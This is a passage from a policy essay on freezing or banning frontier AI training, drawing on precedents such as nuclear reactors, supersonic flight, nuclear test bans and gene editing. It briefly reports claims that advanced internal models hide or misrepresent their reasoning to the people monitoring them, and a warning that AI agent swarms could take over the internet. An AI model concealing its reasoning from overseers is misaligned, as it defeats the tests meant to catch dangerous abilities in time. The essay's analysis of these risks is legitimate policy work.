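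For the company's business plan, the same rule works like a rollback. The data centre already exists, and the rule removes the use that lenders paid for. If running the old model there brings in only $1 billion a year, the company will go from an expected surplus of $2 billion to a shortfall of $1 billion. It will probably fight the rule as hard as Octel fought unleaded petrol. If it goes bankrupt, its customers might lose the old model too, although another firm would have a reason to buy a model that nobody was allowed to replace.

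One answer is that investors differ from users who depend on a technology, because people who put money into a risky venture accept that the law may change. The 1991 asbestos ruling, which protected existing products but not new ones, suggests that the law can protect existing trade more than plans. Governments could also compensate investors. Scher and colleagues point out that the US Constitution allows the government to take private property for public purposes if it compensates the owner, and they suggest using this power to bring chips under control. Paying for the chips would be expensive, and paying for all the profits investors had hoped to earn from them would cost far more.

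Some investors might benefit, because a company that already had the best model could do well if its competitors could not train a better one. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of wanting to concentrate power in Anthropic, and Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, objected that a handful of powerful labs would set the limits for everyone. These critics have commercial interests too, but they are probably right that a limit on new models can favour the owners of existing ones. DuPont had a similar reason to accept the Montreal Protocol, because it had replacements for CFCs.

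Investors' losses are therefore more a political obstacle than a reason to deny that a ban would be preemptive. The obstacle will grow if the cloud companies increase their spending in 2027, as forecasters expect. A government that intends to ban the next generation of models would spare investors some of these losses by announcing the ban before they pay for the data centres.

### The objection that a ban would come too early

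Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who led AI research at Meta for many years, thinks a ban would come too early, whereas the argument from embedding is that restraint comes too late. In June 2026 he compared a treaty on superintelligence to banning jet engines in 1920. The first jet aircraft flew in 1939, so diplomats in 1920 could only have guessed at the design and dangers of the machine they were regulating.

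A critic could consistently argue that both halves of the Collingridge dilemma apply at once, because it is too early to know what superintelligence will look like and too late to restrict the chips, research and general models from which it might come. The two objections would contradict each other if both were about superintelligence itself, since nobody can depend on it yet if it is as remote as the jet engine was in 1920. A government in 1920 that feared some unknown faster aircraft might have had to restrict all work on aircraft engines, which would have hurt the airlines and air forces that were already flying.

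This combined objection is stronger than either half alone because it explains how banning something that does not exist could still do harm. Scher and colleagues partly concede it. They would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they would limit computing power instead. They also accept that their agreement would work badly if researchers found a route to superintelligence that needed few chips. LeCun has long argued that large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence on their own. If he is right, a limit on training them might deprive people of useful products without preventing superintelligence.

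A government can sometimes forbid what a machine might do without knowing how it will work. Diplomats in 1920 could have banned the bombing of cities by any aircraft, whatever its engine. The British bill similarly defines superintelligence by its effects. But a developer may not know whether a model fits the definition until the model exists, which is why the bill also restricts the precursor skills and Scher and colleagues fall back on counting operations.

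LeCun's comparison also depends on its date, 1920. Frank Whittle first ran a jet engine on a test bench in 1937, so anyone who proposed a ban that year would have had a working machine to examine. If superintelligence is likely to grow out of the models that Anthropic and OpenAI are now testing, 1937 is the better comparison. If it needs an entirely different design, 1920 may be about right. Experts disagree about this, and whether a ban is premature depends largely on the answer.

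Anyone who thinks it is too early to ban superintelligence and too late to limit its ingredients should be able to say when the right time for a limit was or will be. If there is never a right time, their objection is to restraint itself. If there is one, it may be short. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that AI might need much stricter rules at some point but that "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves". By September he wanted an immediate slowdown and warned that swarms of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. Amodei also observes that Congress can take several years to act.

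Lawmakers could try to avoid the problem by passing a rule now that takes effect only when a model shows a specified ability. The rule would impose little burden if superintelligence turned out to be remote, and it would spare lawmakers from drafting one after people had come to depend on the technology. The emergency power in the British bill works roughly this way. But such a rule needs tests that detect the ability in time, and Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or misrepresent it to the people monitoring them.

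## Technologies whose next step was stopped while the existing version stayed in use

A rule that stopped companies from training more powerful AI models but let people keep the current ones would be a freeze. Four precedents are fairly similar. American utilities stopped ordering nuclear reactors but kept running the ones they had. The United States banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land. The main nuclear powers gave up test explosions but kept their weapons. Many countries forbid doctors to make genetic changes that a child would inherit, while approving gene therapies for patients. The bans on blinding lasers and human cloning are less similar, because hardly anyone had an existing version to keep. So are the withdrawals of CFCs and leaded petrol, because people had to give them up.

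### American nuclear reactors

American utilities almost stopped ordering reactors in the mid-1970s and later cancelled every one they had ordered after 1973. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, approved no new construction between 1979 and 2012. Companies could still finish reactors they had started building. Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee started up in 2016, 43 years after work on it began, according to Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power*.

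No federal law banned new nuclear plants while allowing existing ones to keep running, but several states restricted new plants. California's 1976 law, for example, barred them until the federal government approved a permanent way to dispose of their waste. Utilities in states without such a law could still apply for permits, but for decades none did.

AI Impacts blames a "regulatory ratchet", in which the commission kept adding rules until new plants no longer made economic sense. If this is right, an ordinary regulator stopped a major industry from expanding while the rest of the economy carried on, which would encourage anyone who wants to do the same to AI.

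According to research on the industry, regulation played a smaller part. Koomey and Hultman (2011) examined whether the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania was to blame for the halt, and they point first to weak demand. Americans' use of electricity had grown by about 7% a year until the early 1970s, and utilities planned for that to continue. After the oil shock of 1973, growth fell to around 3%. Utilities aim for 15–20% more capacity than they need at peak times, but by 1975 they had 35% more. Interest rates then rose to about 20%, which was ruinous for plants that took many years to build. A 1978 law also opened the market to independent power companies, so investors began to bear the risk of cost overruns that utilities had previously passed on to customers.

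Koomey and Hultman also found that about 40% of the cancellations came before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, so neither the accident nor the rules that followed it can explain those. Earlier regulation may still have contributed, because safety rules were already multiplying before the accident, but its effect is hard to separate from other causes. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) traces 72% of the rise in one standard design's cost between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. New rules caused some of this by forcing builders to redo work, but so did starting construction before the engineering was ready.

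Poberejsky and Gex (2024) disagree, arguing that the accident itself halted the growth of the American fleet and stifled innovation. The accident certainly turned many people against nuclear power, but orders had already fallen to very few, and costs also rose in France, Germany and Britain, which had no comparable accident in those years. Regulation probably made a bad investment worse. The case is weak evidence that regulators could stop an industry from growing when its customers want more of its product, as AI customers do.

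Meanwhile, the existing reactors went from producing around 60% of their maximum output in the late 1970s to about 90% since the early 2000s. The commission also let owners raise that maximum and run many plants for 60 years instead of 40. Nuclear power has supplied roughly a fifth of American electricity since the late 1980s, although in 1973 the government had expected it to supply more than half by 2000.

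### Supersonic flight over land

Aircraft flying faster than sound create shock waves that people on the ground hear as a loud bang. In the 1960s the US government flew military jets over several cities to find out how residents would react, and many disliked the noise and the rattling windows. According to NASA, a fighter jet flew too fast and too low over the Air Force Academy in Colorado in May 1968, blowing out 200 windows and injuring a dozen people. Congress stopped paying for an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and a US ban on civilian supersonic flight over land took effect on 27 April 1973.

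Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner, carried its first passengers in January 1976, after the United States had banned civil supersonic flight over land. The ban was therefore preemptive for supersonic passenger travel, but for air travel as a whole it was a freeze, since ordinary airliners kept flying at their existing speeds. Concorde could still fly to American cities from overseas if it slowed down before its sonic boom reached the coast.

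The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which enforces the rule, was concerned about noise but set the limit at the speed of sound, which was easier to check. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) explains that researchers in 1973 could not identify an acceptable level of boom, and that the technology for monitoring and controlling booms was limited. Scher and colleagues' limit on computing power is also a stand-in for the actual concern.

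The ban was only one of Concorde's problems. It used almost three times as much fuel per passenger mile as an ordinary jet, and its tickets cost about twice the usual first-class fare, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supersonic Passenger Flights*. Only the British and French state airlines bought any. But other governments restricted it too, and it lost nearly half its planned routes. A manufacturer considering a better supersonic airliner faced a much smaller market than it would have without the bans.

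Ordinary airliners became much quieter and could fly much farther, but they hardly got any faster. By 2018 the commercial fleet was about 75% quieter than in the 1970s, and Singapore Airlines was flying more than 9,500 miles nonstop to Newark.

The ban held for more than half a century, partly because it had an exception for test flights. The FAA wanted to give future designers a chance to show that they had solved the noise problem. Boom Supersonic did so in February 2025 by flying at a speed and height at which the atmosphere bent the boom back upwards before it reached the ground. That June, an executive order, *Leading the World in Supersonic Flight* (Federal Register, 2025), gave the FAA 180 days to repeal the ban. The FAA took more than a year to propose a replacement, on 2 July 2026 (Greenberg Traurig, *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*). The proposed rule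 would limit the boom's pressure at ground level rather than the aircraft's speed.

A limit that measures a harm indirectly can outlast the reason for it. The FAA's 1973 rule limited speed rather than noise, so it forbade even a supersonic flight that nobody could hear. A limit on computing power might likewise stop a large but harmless AI model. Such a limit should include an exception for testing, as the FAA's rule did, although testing a dangerous AI model is riskier than testing an aircraft over a desert.

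### Nuclear tests

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, largely because they could not agree on how many inspections to allow when a suspicious tremor might have been a bomb rather than an earthquake. No international body enforced the treaty, and each government monitored the others with its own instruments.

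The American and Soviet governments each set off more bombs after the treaty than before it, and the world's arsenals roughly doubled by the mid-1980s. In 1974 the two countries agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibited all nuclear explosions, but it has never come into force because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. Even so, by the end of 2025 only India, Pakistan and North Korea had openly tested a weapon since the 1996 treaty opened for signature.

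AI Impacts suggests that the test bans helped keep bombs from becoming more powerful, noting that the largest nuclear explosion took place in 1961. That may be partly true, since nobody could safely test such a bomb underground. But armies also lost interest in enormous bombs once missiles became accurate enough to destroy targets with smaller ones.

Weapons continued to improve without test explosions. American laboratories now study their warheads with supercomputers and with experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction. The navy also gave an old submarine warhead a new fuse that times the detonation better, without increasing the warhead's explosive power. Hans Kristensen and two colleagues estimated in 2017 that such changes had roughly tripled the ability of America's ballistic missiles to destroy protected targets such as missile silos.

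### Heritable genome editing

Many governments allow gene therapy, which alters cells in a patient's body in ways the patient's children do not inherit, but prohibit heritable editing. Heritable editing alters an embryo, egg or sperm, so the change can pass to every later generation. A Council of Europe convention has prohibited heritable changes since 1997, when regulators in Europe and America had not yet approved any gene therapy. Since December 2015, the US Congress has used its annual spending laws to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would involve edited embryos. Françoise Baylis and colleagues reviewed national policies in 2020 and found 75 countries that prohibited heritable editing and none that expressly permitted it.

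China had guidelines against starting pregnancies with edited embryos when He Jiankui did so to try to make children resistant to HIV. He forged ethical approval and recruited couples through a Beijing support group for people with HIV. Twin girls were born in 2018, and a third child was born later. A court convicted him of practising medicine illegally and sentenced him to prison. China has since made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

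Other clinics did not follow He Jiankui's example. Most scientists condemned the breach, and governments tightened their rules. But the breach required little new technology. The editing tool, CRISPR, was already in laboratories all over the world, and fertility clinics already knew how to create embryos and transfer them to a womb.

Since then the permitted technology has improved quickly. Britain approved the first CRISPR therapy, for two inherited blood disorders, in November 2023. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with an editing drug they had designed in about six months for his specific mutation. The drug used a newer method that changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands. Greater precision is good for patients, but it also weakens one of the main safety objections to editing embryos.

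### Why a freeze meets less resistance

In all four cases, people who used the existing technology had little reason to fight the limit, because passengers could still fly, patients could still get their treatments and armed forces could keep their bombs. Many airlines were not eager for supersonic jets either, since they had invested heavily in slower ones and doubted that supersonic jets would be profitable.

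Companies with an existing product may support a freeze. In 2015 Edward Lanphier, who ran a company developing gene therapies, joined several other scientists in calling for a halt to editing human embryos. They worried partly that a public outcry over embryo editing would damage research on treatments for patients.

The two main nuclear test bans suggest that people also care about being able to keep improving what they have. The US Senate approved the 1963 treaty by 80 votes to 19, after President Kennedy promised a vigorous programme of underground tests. In 1999 it rejected the 1996 treaty, which banned underground tests too. Both treaties let the United States keep every warhead, but the second would have left fewer ways to develop new ones, and its opponents also doubted that anyone could detect all cheating.

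A freeze on AI would probably face less opposition from users than a rollback would. An insurance company could keep assessing claims with its present model, and the people who protested when OpenAI retired GPT-4o might welcome a rule that slowed the release of replacements. AI companies would still resist a freeze because, unlike the airlines of 1971, they are spending heavily on the next models as well as selling the current ones.

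Any country whose best model was well behind the leaders' would also have a reason to object to a freeze on training, because it would suspect that the freeze would preserve their dominance. France and China refused to sign the 1963 treaty while they were still developing their weapons. France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974, and China until 1980. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, attributes the failure of an American plan for international control of atomic energy in the 1940s to Soviet suspicion that it would preserve American dominance.

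### What a freeze keeps alive

Keeping the existing version in use makes a freeze on the next one easier to accept but also easier to break. Customers continue to pay for the existing version, and their money supports companies, skilled staff and equipment that could be used for the next one.

Using the existing version of a technology preserves more of the skill needed for the next step when the two are similar. Running a reactor does not teach anyone to build one, and after three decades with hardly any new projects, American construction crews had lost much of their skill, which made the halt partly self-sustaining. When a utility in Georgia set out to build two reactors, its cost estimate rose from $14 billion to $25 billion by 2020. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that workers on recent plants were up to thirteen times less productive than the industry had expected.

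Nuclear weapons differ because the United States deliberately preserves its ability to test them. It pays scientists to maintain the warheads and keeps a test site in Nevada available. In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered tests to resume, but his energy secretary said the tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Of the four technologies, gene editing has the greatest overlap between the existing version and the next step, since a laboratory that designs a therapy uses many of the skills and tools it would need to edit an embryo.

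AI is much more like gene editing than like reactors. Engineers who improve a permitted model know most of what they would need to train a forbidden one, and they could use the same chips. Scher and colleagues would limit training but leave 16 chips unmonitored. Those chips would need about two years to reach the limit, while a data centre with 100,000 of them would reach it in about three hours. An illicit reactor would take years to build and be hard to hide, but inspectors of a data centre would have to notice a violation almost at once.

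AI Impacts expects progress in algorithms to slow dramatically during a long pause, as money and talent move to other industries. That is plausible if the pause makes AI unprofitable, but less so under a freeze, because more than a billion people would still be using AI and companies would still compete for them. Each company would put more effort into making its permitted model cheaper and better because it couldn't offer a larger one.

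### How a permitted AI model can get better

Airliners can become quieter, safer and more economical for fifty years without coming any closer to making a sonic boom. The new fuse on the American warhead is a more worrying comparison for AI, because it made a permitted weapon more dangerous without changing what the treaties limit. Developers can similarly make a model more dangerous after its original training is finished.

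One method is to give the model longer to work. In 2024 OpenAI tested its model o1 on a difficult mathematics examination for American school students. It solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each. The same model scored 83% when OpenAI took its most common answer from 64 attempts at each problem, and 93% when a scoring program chose among 1,000 attempts. Making 1,000 attempts takes roughly 1,000 times as much computing as making one, but a company or government with plenty of chips could do that for an important problem, and a limit on training would not prevent it.

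Developers can also improve a model after its main training, for example by teaching it to use a search engine or to check its work step by step. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) found that most of the techniques it examined raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training would have, and some raised them more than a twentyfold increase would have. Teaching a model to use these techniques typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

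Scher and colleagues' draft would allow DeepSeek-R1 further training equal to 2.5% of the original amount, enough for its developer to apply two typical techniques for improving a trained model. Their benefits would not multiply, because the two techniques may correct the same mistakes and current models already include many such techniques. Still, an allowance meant for modest updates could permit a substantial gain in ability. The draft also restricts research, but this would help only if inspectors could detect the work, and much of it needs few chips.

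Stopping the next step is harder with open-weight models, because anyone with a copy can add tools or run the model for longer. Hatz notes that releasing a trained model has no direct parallel in the nuclear field.

Negotiators could tighten an AI freeze over time, as they did with nuclear tests, by lowering the limit on training as methods improve. That would slow the arrival of new models but would not restrict those already exempt. To restrict those, governments would have to limit how long a model may work on a problem, how many copies may run together or which tools it may use. These rules would affect people who already use the models at work, such as insurance claims staff and programmers. The freeze was meant to spare them, but the more tightly it restricted existing models, the more it would disrupt their work.
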